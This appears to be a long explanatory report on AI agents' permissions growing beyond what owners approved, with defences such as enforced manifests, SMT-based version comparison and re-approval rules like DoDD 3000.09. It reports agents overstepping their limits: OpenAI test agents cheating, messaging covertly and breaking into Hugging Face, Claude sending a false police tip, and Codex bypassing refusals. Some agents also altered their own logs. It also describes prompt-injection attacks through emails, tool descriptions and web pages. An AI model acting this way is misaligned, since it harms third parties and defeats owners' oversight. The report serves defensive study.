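Outsiders know least about how these systems are actually used. The US military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the Iran conflict and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. Outsiders cannot check that statement against a record of what the tools did. Even Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. The version for national security users recorded a risk score for each prompt. These scores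 might have helped an auditor find new kinds of use, but Anthropic had no access to them.

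## How an AI agent's actions grow during use

The Pentagon needed new contract language before it could use an unchanged model for more purposes. An AI agent's range of actions can grow during an ordinary job without any change to its contract, policy or code, because the model chooses each action as it works. The user sets a goal and usually can't know in advance which steps the agent will take.

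### How an agent acts

Suppose the owner of an online shop asks an agent to update some prices and then e-mail the manager. The agent works in a loop:

1. The model reads the request and proposes an action, such as opening the price list.
2. The software around the model compares the action with its rules. It may allow the action, block it, or show the user an approval prompt.
3. A tool, which is an ordinary program, carries out the action. To reach another system, such as the shop's website, the tool presents a credential, for example a password or an access key.
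4. The software passes the result back to the model, which proposes another action or stops.

On its own, the model only produces text. Tools and credentials determine what the agent can do, which often differs from what the rules, the prompts and the user's request permit. For example, a key that lets the agent change a product's price may also let it delete the product. The website checks only the key, because it has no record of what the owner asked for.

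An approval prompt gives the user a chance to catch the difference, but not every agent shows one. Claude Code's auto mode runs tools without asking the user first, and it has been the default since mid-August 2026, according to TNW's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*.

### Permissions kept after the task

The shop's agent needs to change the price list once. If it can still change the list when it later writes to the manager, a mistake in that step can also alter prices. This counts as growth if the owner approved only one edit, but not if they approved edits for the whole session.

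*CreepScope*, published in October 2026, offers a way to count such leftovers. The researchers wrote 12 workflows, four each for file storage, communication and cloud computing. Each workflow has four to seven steps, and each step needs one permission that no other step needs. The researchers then replayed the same steps under four authorization policies:

- Full Access gives the agent every permission in that field from start to finish.
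- Static Task Scope gives it all the permissions the task will need at the start, and never removes them.
- Monotonic On-Demand gives it each permission when a step first needs it, and never removes it.
- Step Lease gives it only the current step's permission and removes it when the step ends.

Let Aₜ be the set of permissions the agent could use at step t, and Nₜ the set that step needs. Capability-step exposure (CSE) counts the unneeded permissions at each step and adds them up over all T steps:

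CSE = |A₁ \ N₁| + |A₂ \ N₂| + … + |A_T \ N_T|

Here "\" means "without" and the bars mean "the number of". Residual privilege debt (RPD) is the number of permissions the agent could still use after the last step.

A task might have three steps: reading a file, changing a setting, and sending a message. Under Static Task Scope, the agent holds two unneeded permissions at every step, so CSE is 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. Under Monotonic On-Demand, CSE is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3. Both policies leave an RPD of 3. Under Step Lease, CSE and RPD are both zero.

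Monotonic On-Demand looks twice as good as Static Task Scope, but it removes nothing any sooner. A permission can be unneeded because the agent got it early, because its last use has passed (stale), or because the task never required it. In the example, Static Task Scope's score of 6 consists of three early and three stale units. Monotonic On-Demand avoids the early ones and keeps the same three stale ones. The full replay gave the same pattern. These are averages over the 12 workflows:

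| Policy | CSE | Early | Stale | Never required | RPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Access | 117.33 | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 22.33 |
| Static Task Scope | 26 | 13 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Monotonic On-Demand | 13 | 0 | 13 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Step Lease | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These three kinds of permission have different remedies. Narrowing the grant removes permissions the task never requires, and granting permissions later removes the early ones, but only expiry removes the stale ones. A company that moved its agents from Full Access to Static Task Scope would reduce CSE by more than three quarters but keep every stale permission it started with.

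The study replays fixed traces, so no model makes any choices and the results do not estimate how agents behave. The stale figure follows from workflow length, because a workflow of T steps that adds one permission per step and removes none always produces T(T − 1)/2 stale units, which is 6 for four steps and 21 for seven. The large figure for Full Access depends on how many permissions the researchers included in each field. Step Lease's perfect score depends on the researchers knowing in advance what each step needs, which a real system would have to predict.

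A small separate test did use a live model, Qwen2 7B, on one simulated e-mail task. In 12 of 24 runs, after the agent had sent its assigned e-mail, the researchers planted a message asking it to send a second e-mail to an outsider. The model tried to comply all 12 times. The second e-mail went out in all nine runs under the first three policies and in none of the three under Step Lease. The agent finished its assigned task in every run. The planted message is misuse by an outsider, not scope creep, but it worked only when the agent still had permission to send e-mail. The three repetitions under each policy had identical results, so they add little to a single demonstration.

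### Permitted steps that add up

Letting permissions expire does not prevent harm that an agent can cause with permissions still in proper use. For example, an agent that can read customer records and send e-mail can e-mail those records to a stranger. With 20 tools, there are 400 possible sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three, so an owner can't approve each one beforehand.

In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents communicated with each other by using their permission to install software packages. OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another during a test, but they found that they could leave messages in the shared store from which they installed packages. This took only the minimal permission needed to install packages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates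 AI models. Shortly afterward, some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Approval prompts don't solve this problem, because each one shows a single step. After a researcher used a web page to lead Claude Code through a series of small decisions, TNW wrote that each decision was defensible but that nobody had approved the whole series.

### A tool that changes after approval

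Suppose a shop owner lets an AI agent use a tool that looks up delivery times, and six months later the tool's supplier adds a function that cancels deliveries. The agent's permission is still "use the delivery tool", so it can now cancel deliveries even though its list of permitted actions hasn't changed. Knight Capital had a similar problem in 2012, when a flag it had reused for a new function triggered old code on a server that had not been updated.

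Agents are more exposed than ordinary programs to changes made after approval, because the model learns how to use a tool by reading a description, which the supplier may write. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes a malicious tool server that an agent can't distinguish from a legitimate one and that leaks data through instructions hidden in its tools' descriptions. That server is harmful from the start, but a supplier who can edit a tool's description could add such instructions after approval, when the owner is no longer checking it.

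### A stronger model behind old permissions

Some permissions are safe only because the agent isn't good enough to exploit them. A booking system might have a gap in its checks that a weaker model would never find. If the owner switches to a stronger model and keeps the agent's credentials, the agent could exploit the gap without any change to its permissions.

The security firm Aikido tested something close to this in August 2026, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* reported. In nine of 10 runs, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 got past a simulated gym's limit on how early members could book. In two runs it also canceled another simulated member's reservation. The test recreated an incident that an Australian software developer had reported. It shows what a capable model can do when checks are weak, but TechRepublic mentions no comparison with a weaker model, which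 would be needed to attribute the behavior to the upgrade.

The same question applies to the Hugging Face break-in. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent", and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Persistence may well have mattered, since an agent that gives up early does not look for a way around its limits. But the public version of METR's report does not include the number of agents OpenAI launched with each model, so the research model's share might be high partly because OpenAI launched more agents with it.

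### Users who approve by habit

A user can also widen an agent's permissions one click at a time. In a study published in October, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permission requests. Respondents could give several answers:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
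- 33.6% said they skim them.
- 20.6% said they approve by default.
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

These figures are probably too favorable, because people tend to overstate how careful they are. The respondents were also volunteers from the researchers' contacts and online communities, and more than half worked in Sweden or Brazil, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

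In interviews, practitioners explained the habit. "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests," one said. Another said they had three hours to deliver some work and decided not to read anything. A third said that an agent stops saving time if its user has to click on something every 10 seconds.

Practitioners seem to focus on the requests that matter most. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Focusing this way is sensible if the prompt makes the risk clear, but one interviewee had approved an action and then watched the agent do something they hadn't expected.

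Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The paper describes a more worrying experiment in which a researcher named Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went too far. The participants explicitly approved most of these excessive actions. Rules that users wrote in advance blocked less overreach than prompts or automated review did.

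When one approval covers more than one action, a user who clicks out of habit can cause lasting growth in what the agent may do. Some coding agents let the user approve a type of action for the whole session or longer, and researchers have proposed systems that predict future permissions from past ones. Such a system could treat a tired user's clicks as considered preferences. The growth would be formally open, because the user approved it, but it would also fit Koops's description of a change whose significance nobody noticed.

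After one interviewee refused several requests for permission from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, it stopped asking and continued another way. The interviewee could not tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Other agents went beyond their tasks using access they already had. One was asked to change a single project but had access to the whole workspace, and it changed other projects too.

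### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent had instructions to attack a test target only through one specified flaw. ExploitGym's developers estimate that about 30–40% of the targets could not be successfully attacked through the specified flaw. Many of the agents with these impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

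About 1,200 agents found the shared message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, where they reached private code and database records. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, and were less interested in stealing answers. The agents expected the scorer to check whether they had used the permitted flaw, and they attacked to get around that check, but OpenAI had not switched one on.

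The agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. They joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating research, and because they tended to help other agents. One researcher suggested that training to collaborate might explain this, but METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question.

OpenAI had an earlier warning. In June, agents had been leaving messages in the same package store, and some had gained administrator access to it. After an outage on July 4, OpenAI worked on the flaw behind that access and replaced the store, which erased the messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the next day new agents were leaving messages again, because the ordinary permission to install packages still allowed it.

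METR's account is unusually detailed for an incident inside an AI company. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. That was too much for them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They found no sign that it lied but could not rule it out. In about 7% of the records, agents had altered how their own actions appeared, though the alterations METR found were only small, obvious tests. An owner who compares an agent's log with its permitted actions therefore needs a log that the agent can't change.

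The case is only a partial guide to how agents act in ordinary use, because these agents were under evaluation, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally limit GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking, and the task was offensive from the start. Their scope grew from a test target to a company unrelated to the test.

### Claude's actions on real websites

The actions that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 were milder and closer to everyday use. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories:

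- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
- getting around limits in the tool Claude uses to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a made-up tip about a homicide, writing, "I may have information regarding this case" (IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026)). Any visitor could fill in the form, so no security check on the website would have detected the problem.

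Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. Outsiders can't easily test that assessment, because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names and many details, partly at those organizations' request. Anthropic notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*. This removed a capability rather than a permission, because Anthropic had never given Claude permission to do these things.

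Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than four earlier ones, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. Claude was told it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a setup error had connected it to the real internet (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). Human mistakes partly explain those incidents, but they explain less of what happened when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

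### Growth without a grant

The OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face and Claude sent the police a tip without anyone's permission. Neither incident was a malfunction, because the agents carried out unapproved actions, often with considerable skill. The range of their actions grew while their permissions stayed the same. In the upgrade cases, people decided to expand what the system was permitted to do. The Navy decided that the SM-6 should hit ships, so there was a decision to find and an official to question. FTX also decided to exempt Alameda, though it kept the exemption secret.

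An upgrade also gives every missile of that version the same new function, which is present at every inspection, whereas an agent may overstep in one run and behave properly in the next. If a model oversteps in nine of 43 runs, a single test will miss the problem about four times in five, and 10 tests will all miss it about one time in 10. Tests between versions therefore have to measure how often an agent does something, as well as whether it can.

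Responsibility is harder to assign when no one approved an agent's new action. Usually, people made only an earlier, routine decision, such as connecting a test to the internet or letting agents share a package store. Owners can make those decisions more carefully if they list what an agent may do in a permission manifest that software can read and enforce.

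## Writing down and enforcing an agent's permitted actions

A permission manifest applies the principle of least privilege, under which a program holds only the permissions its current task needs. If the owner writes the manifest before switching the agent on, it records P0, the first approved set of actions, which the owner can compare with every later version.

### A manifest for a network defense agent

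Suppose a company with 400 office computers wants an AI agent to defend its network at night, when only one analyst is on call. The head of security decides that the agent may read logs, isolate the company's own computers (cut them off from the network), and block outside addresses at the company's own firewall. The manifest might look like this:

| Action | Allowed targets | Limits on number and rate | Expiry | Who approves |
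|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Firewall and office computer logs, but not the text of e-mails | 60 searches an hour | Permission ends after 90 days | Head of security, in advance |
| Isolate a computer | Company computers whose names begin with "office-" | 2 an hour | Each isolation ends after 4 hours; permission ends after 90 days | Head of security, in advance; the analyst on call for each one above the limit |
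| Block an address | One outside address at a time, at the company's firewall, and none on the protected list | 50 an hour | Each block ends after 24 hours; permission ends after 90 days | Head of security, in advance |
| Anything else | None | None | None | Nobody: the software refuses it |

The protected list contains addresses the company can't do without, such as its payroll provider's.

The rate limit and expiry time together cap how many of the agent's actions can be in effect at once. At two isolations an hour lasting four hours each, the agent can isolate at most eight computers (2% of the total) at once without asking anyone. It can block at most 50 × 24 = 1,200 addresses at once. If someone stops a faulty agent, all its blocks expire within a day.

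The limits on targets matter just as much. If the agent could block address ranges, a single request could cut off 16.7 million addresses and still count as one of the 50.

The agent must also be unable to edit the manifest, the protected list or the names of computers. If it could rename a server to "office-401", it could isolate that server without changing the manifest.

### Checking each request outside the model

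If the owner only included the manifest in the agent's instructions, the model might misread or ignore it. To enforce the manifest, the owner puts an ordinary program between the model and its tools. When the agent asks to isolate office-212 for four hours, the program goes through these steps:

1. It looks for a rule about isolating computers. If there is none, it refuses.
2. It checks that the name begins with "office-" and that the requested time is no more than four hours.
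3. It checks its own count of isolations in the past hour.
4. If the request is within the limits, it passes the request to the tool, which holds the password for the network equipment. Otherwise it refuses, or asks the analyst if only the hourly limit stands in the way.

This check is deterministic, so the same request, manifest and count always produce the same answer, no matter how persuasive the text that led the model to make the request. The model never has the password, so it can't use the equipment without going through the check.

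Shi, He and colleagues (2025) built Progent, a system of this kind. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on the details of a request, and allows or forbids requests that meet them. Rules that forbid requests take priority over rules that allow them, and Progent blocks any request that matches no rule. When it blocks a request, it can stop the agent, ask the user, or send the model an error message so that the model can try something else.

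Unlike the company's fixed manifest, Progent has an AI model write the rules for each task and propose changes along the way. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that arrived by e-mail. At first the agent may only search for that e-mail. One item on the list is to post a summary of recent e-mails to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The AI model therefore proposes rules that allow reading e-mail and posting messages, which need approval because they widen the agent's permissions. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the AI model limits posting to that name, and the software applies this narrower rule automatically.

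One of the e-mails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the instruction causes the AI model to propose a rule that allows sending e-mail, the software classifies the rule as an expansion of the agent's permissions, and the approver can refuse it.

Progent reduced successful attacks in two tests that hide instructions in material an agent reads. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and only 1.0% with it. On ASB, the other test, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many of their proper tasks with Progent as without it.

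Those results come from a setup that approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. On AgentDojo, the initial rules alone reduced the attack success rate to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so the reviewer had few decisions to make.

The AgentDojo comparison also supports setting limits on targets. A simpler defense removed whole tools that a task did not seem to need, but did not check the details of each request. It stopped fewer attacks than Progent and blocked more useful work.

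Both tests measure misuse by outsiders, not how often agents overstep on their own. The check works the same way in either case because it doesn't depend on why the agent made a request. It would have stopped Claude from sending a police department a false tip if the manifest had not allowed it to submit web forms. But OpenAI's agents could still have left each other messages in the package store, because they were allowed to install packages.

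The check also has to cover every tool. Progent can run as a separate server without changes to the agent's code, but it then misses tools built into the agent. Shi and colleagues cover those tools by having developers add a few lines to the agent's code.

Other designs follow data from one step to the next, which helps when permitted steps add up to an unpermitted result. CaMeL, for example, works out the flow of a task from the user's request alone, so text the agent reads later can't redirect it. According to Shi and colleagues, this requires changes inside the agent and makes it less useful. In *FAVA*, published in July 2026, a program either finds a set of permissions that keeps protected data away from forbidden destinations or shows the path by which the data would reach one.

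### Using an AI judge or asking a person

The owner could instead have a second AI model or a person judge each request. Suppose an attacker plants a line in the company's logs that leads the agent to request a block on the address of the company's bank, and the head of security forgot to put the bank on the protected list. The deterministic check would approve the request. An AI judge might recognize the bank's address, but it could also believe the attacker's text. The analyst on call might recognize the address too, but could miss it after reviewing dozens of requests that night.

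An AI judge's error rate matters more as the agent makes more requests. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues used choices from 205 people to predict when users would let an agent share their data. The predictions matched users' choices 85.1% of the time, and 94.4% when the system answered only if it was confident. Accuracy was 66.9% when the system had no record of a user's earlier choices.

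At the confident system's error rate, a judge reviewing 50 blocks an hour would get about three wrong, though blocking addresses is a different kind of decision. Participants often granted too much or too little access, so a prediction could match a participant's choice and still be a poor decision.

An AI judge is less risky if it can only refuse requests. The owner can run the deterministic check first and have the judge review only the requests that pass. The judge might then block useful work, but no one could trick it into widening the agent's permissions.

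### The 2026 survey of permission systems

Researchers have proposed many permission systems, but commercial agents work quite differently. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 papers and systems that let individual users' permissions differ, and tested five commercial agents. They found three common aims in the research:

- Twelve systems try to reduce the work users have to do, for example by letting them write rules in ordinary language.
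- Eleven use formal rules, which have a precise enough meaning for software to analyze.
- Twelve enforce their rules deterministically.

Michael and Roesner concluded that no system fully achieves all three, although they list FORGE under each. They class Progent as a system whose users write the rules, but in the version described above an AI model writes them, so that version may also come close to achieving all three.

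None of the 21 systems has a proof that its enforcement program works correctly. A proof would be especially valuable because this program is a small part of an agent and limits everything else the agent does. *Agenra* (2026), published in August after the review ended, begins to address this gap by describing a permission language with a verified core. Only six of the 21 clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

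Michael and Roesner tested the commercial agents in late May and early June 2026:

- The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked" for each permission. Under "Needs approval", it sometimes decided for itself that a request needed no approval.
- Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, asked before using files. Once a user had granted access in a session, they could not withdraw it within the app, and the access was still there if they reopened that session later.
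- ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that a permission covered. Users could not approve actions in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking.
- Codex asked users by default. They could switch on an AI reviewer, but only for every tool in the session at once.

The Claude chatbot's behavior is the most worrying for anyone relying on a written permission. It created an e-mail draft without asking, even though "Needs approval" was selected, and its request was tagged as requiring no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. They reproduced the behavior at least three times and reported it to Anthropic on July 2.

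According to the setting, a person would decide whether to create the draft, but an AI model decided instead. A draft does little harm, and a user who asks for one may well want it created without a further question. But because the setting did not work as described, the company in the example should test whether its agent contacts the analyst before a third isolation.

### Comparing version 2 with version 1

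Suppose the agent's supplier proposes a version 2 that can query a remote host, meaning it can check what services an outside machine runs. The company needs to know everything the new manifest would allow that the old one refused. Someone comparing the two manifests by eye would see the new action but could easily miss a small change in a condition.

A program called an SMT solver can search for the difference. According to the primer in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), it takes a logical formula and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Let A(P) be the set of requests that manifest P allows. Version 2 adds nothing if

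A(P₂) \ A(P₁)

is empty, so the solver looks for a request that version 2 allows and version 1 refuses. Shi and colleagues use this method to separate expansions from narrowings, checking one tool at a time.

Suppose version 2 also shortens blocks to 12 hours and changes how the manifest identifies office computers. The solver would find the following:

| Action | Version 1 | Version 2 | A request only version 2 allows |
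|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | 60 searches an hour | No change | None |
| Block an address | Up to 24 hours | Up to 12 hours | None |
| Isolate a computer | Name begins with "office-" | Name contains "office" | Isolate backoffice-payroll |
| Query a remote host | No rule | Any outside address | Query 198.51.100.7 |

For blocks, the solver looks for a duration that is at most 12 hours but more than 24, and proves that none exists. Version 1 has no rule for remote queries and so permits none, which makes any outside address a counterexample. The change to isolations would let the agent cut off a payroll server, even though it looks like a minor cleanup.

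*AutoCedar* (July 2026) applies the same kind of comparison to rules that an AI model writes in Cedar, a permission language. Before the model starts writing, people review the material that determines what its rules will be compared against, so the model can't choose its own standard. The solver covers every request the system can describe, including cases that people writing test requests might not think of.

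Changes to rate limits are harder to detect. Suppose version 2 also raises the limit on isolations from two an hour to ten. Version 1 already allowed each individual isolation, so a solver that ignores earlier requests finds nothing new.

In one of *Agenra*'s examples, a program called Dyad raised its limit on free messages from 5 to 10. If a user can send each message to either of two chats, there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 possible sequences of up to n messages, including the empty one. The change increased the number of permitted sequences from 63 to 2,047 without permitting any new individual message.

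The company can handle this by including the count in the request. The solver would then find "isolate office-17 when the agent has already isolated two computers this hour", which only version 2 allows without the analyst's approval.

The solver shows that a request is new, but a person has to decide whether to allow it, and rules on changes may determine who decides. Querying someone else's machine is an offensive function, though it does far less harm than shutting the machine down.

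Progent compares each proposed change only with the current rules, so the company would need a separate comparison with version 1 to see how far the agent has moved from P0.

Comparing manifests also can't detect a change inside an approved tool, as when the delivery tool's supplier let it cancel deliveries. The company can catch such changes by adding a digital fingerprint of each tool's code and description to the manifest and having the software refuse any tool that no longer matches its fingerprint.

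### Three weaknesses of permission lists

The same action can serve defense or attack. Isolating one computer can stop an infection from spreading, but isolating all 400 would shut the company down as effectively as an attacker could. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* describes the same problem with AI models' hacking skills, which makes it hard to build safeguards that are both strong and precise. A manifest can address part of the problem by limiting which machines an action can target and how many, as well as which actions are allowed. If the agent needs remote queries only to check the company's own web servers, the manifest can restrict queries to those servers. But a permitted query could still be preparation for an attack rather than routine maintenance.

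People who write lists also overlook cases. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for guarantees that depend heavily on correct and complete handwritten rules, which are easy to get wrong. Refusing everything unlisted helps, because a forgotten action then causes an interruption rather than a breach. But it doesn't help when a rule is too broad or a list of exceptions is too short, as with the company's bank.

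Testing can find some rules that are too broad. *Aletheia* (September 2026) tests a coding agent on the same task with and without a particular permission, keeping its instructions the same. If the agent still produces correct work without the permission, it did not need it for that task. This would be a poor test for emergency powers, because when there is no attack, the defense agent would do just as well without permission to isolate anything.

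Tight lists can block useful work, and defenders may need to act quickly. If malicious software infects 20 office computers, the agent can isolate only eight at once without approval, so the manifest lets the analyst approve more. The company could also write an emergency manifest in advance, with higher limits that expire after an hour, and let the analyst switch it on. This would speed up the response, but a mistake by the analyst would do more damage.

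Revising a manifest can cause the same problem. *Agenra* made 67 systematic changes to permission rules. Seven of the altered versions allowed too much and 24 lost useful functions, including two that did both. These changes were artificial, so the numbers don't measure how often people make each mistake. But because a revision can cause either one, the company should test version 2 on ordinary work as well as search it for new permissions.

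### Withholding permission or removing capability

A manifest restricts what an agent may do but does not change the model's skills. When a model is good at hacking, AI developers can do the same on a larger scale by keeping the skill and controlling who uses it, or they can try to leave the skill out of the model.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two, released on November 9, 2026, are the same underlying model with different access rules. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, but organizations must apply for Mythos. The safeguards seem to make Fable only slightly less capable for ordinary users in at least one field. Fable scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and Mythos scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks that trigger Fable's safeguards.

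Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* divides access for security work into three tiers, which cover Mythos 5.2 and several other models:

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analyzing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Authorized break-in tests, developing attack tools | Organizations | Up to 75 |
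| Specialized Access | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 |

The tiers resemble the company's manifest, with permitted actions, numerical limits and a named approver. Every tier forbids some activities, including extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a website or network. Approval covers an organization's own systems, and work for clients needs separate approval. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that violates its policies.

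Unlike the company's deterministic check, Anthropic's enforcement relies partly on AI filters, which sometimes block permitted work. According to Anthropic, when Fable 5 came out in June, its safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, sometimes by harmless requests.

For an ordinary Fable user, the hacking skills are a dormant function because filters block them. The filters make access easy to grant or withdraw, but anyone who gets past them can use the skills in full. SecurityWeek reported that for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic both avoided training directly on offensive hacking tasks and blocked requests to write code that exploits a flaw.

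Access tiers don't work for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run. Its developer can't check who is using it, remove a user's access or keep filters in place. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 helped with hacking in British and American government tests, and that its safeguards did not block it from doing so.

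Moonshot tried to reduce the skill itself in the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by removing cyberattack material from its training. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released version still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%.

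The removal worked only partly, probably because finding and exploiting flaws draws on general programming skill. No setting can restore the lost part of the ability, but someone with the model's weights and suitable training data might be able to train it back in. Defenders lose it too, and Moonshot can't restore it only for the ones it trusts.

The company running the defense agent can remove capabilities much more precisely, because it controls the agent's passwords and connections. The agent needs to reach the logs, the network equipment and its AI model's provider. If the company blocks all other connections from the agent's server, a query to an unknown remote host will fail even if someone approves version 2 by mistake.

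## Rules that require fresh approval when a system changes

A team that wants a new version of a network-defense agent will probably approve its new functions if no one else has a say. Some laws and policies therefore contain re-approval triggers, which are changes that require a system's owner to have it reviewed again.

### Directive 3000.09 as a procedure

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) has an unusually explicit list of triggers for fresh approval. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself. A weapon that an operator can watch and stop is "operator-supervised" but still autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

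For a new weapon, the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The military service developing the weapon works out whether the directive applies. It excludes cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines, among other things.
2. The service checks whether the weapon is exempt from senior review. If so, it documents the reason before formal development and again before fielding (putting the weapon into operational use).
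3. If the weapon isn't exempt, three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for "appropriate levels of human judgment", limits engagements in time and area, and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets.
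4. Before fielding, three officials must approve it again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. By then they need test results and a completed legal review instead of plans and a preliminary one. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in how and where the weapon is used.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews if there is an urgent military need. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

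The most important exemption for defensive systems covers operator-supervised weapons that select and engage "materiel targets" (equipment) for local defense. These weapons must be protecting a crewed platform or an occupied installation by intercepting attacks that leave very little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers. A similar exemption covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are also exempt. All of these weapons still need testing, a legal review and ordinary approval.

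A weapon that has already passed senior review needs a new one, before development and again before fielding, if any of five things "substantially differ" from what the officials approved:

- its algorithms
- its intended missions
- the environments it is meant to operate in
- its intended target sets
- the countermeasures it is expected to face

Combatant commanders, who run military operations, must also ensure that nobody uses or modifies an exempt weapon beyond its exemption without specific approval. Because this duty covers use as well as modification, it is the part of the directive best suited to catching the expanded use of a weapon that has not itself changed.

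None of this applies to network defenses. If the military gave an automated network defense the ability to break into foreign computers, the change would need whatever orders govern cyber operations but would not trigger a review under the directive.

### An exempt ship-defense system gains new targets

Suppose a crewed warship has a system that fires at incoming missiles by itself while an operator watches. It is exempt, so the three officials have never reviewed it. The Navy then considers several additions:

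| New target | Still within the exemption? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Armed drones flying at the ship | Yes | No |
| Crewed speedboats attacking the ship | Probably, if a boat with people aboard counts as materiel | Depends on that reading |
| Missiles heading for another crewed ship 30 kilometers away | Probably, since the exemption includes "networked defense", though it also requires "local defense" | Depends on how far "local" reaches |
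| A launcher on shore that fired a minute ago, chosen by the system | No, because hitting it does not intercept an attack | Yes, twice |
| The same launcher, chosen by the operator | Unclear | Unclear |

The directive requires a review of the fourth addition, which is an offensive function. The fifth uses the same missile to hit the same launcher. On one reading, it needs no review because the system's autonomous defense of the ship and its strike on a launcher the operator selects are each exempt. On another, the system is no longer exempt, because the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons excludes any weapon that also has an autonomous mode.

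Whether the directive requires senior review therefore depends mainly on who selects the target, and much less on whether the target is attacking. An SM-6 fired at a ship the crew has chosen would normally count as semi-autonomous, so its anti-ship mode need not have triggered a senior review even under the current text.

The phrase "substantially differ" matters only once a system has a senior approval to compare changes with, so it does not affect any of these five decisions. Suppose the officials approve automatic attacks on launchers, and the Navy then wants to add coastal radars. The directive requires a new review if the target set differs so much that it falls "outside the scope of what was previously approved". Radars are clearly outside an approval for "anti-ship missile launchers within 50 kilometers", but the Navy could reasonably argue that an approval for "coastal threats to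 the ship" already includes them. The officials who write the first approval therefore decide, perhaps without meaning to, how many later changes they will have to review.

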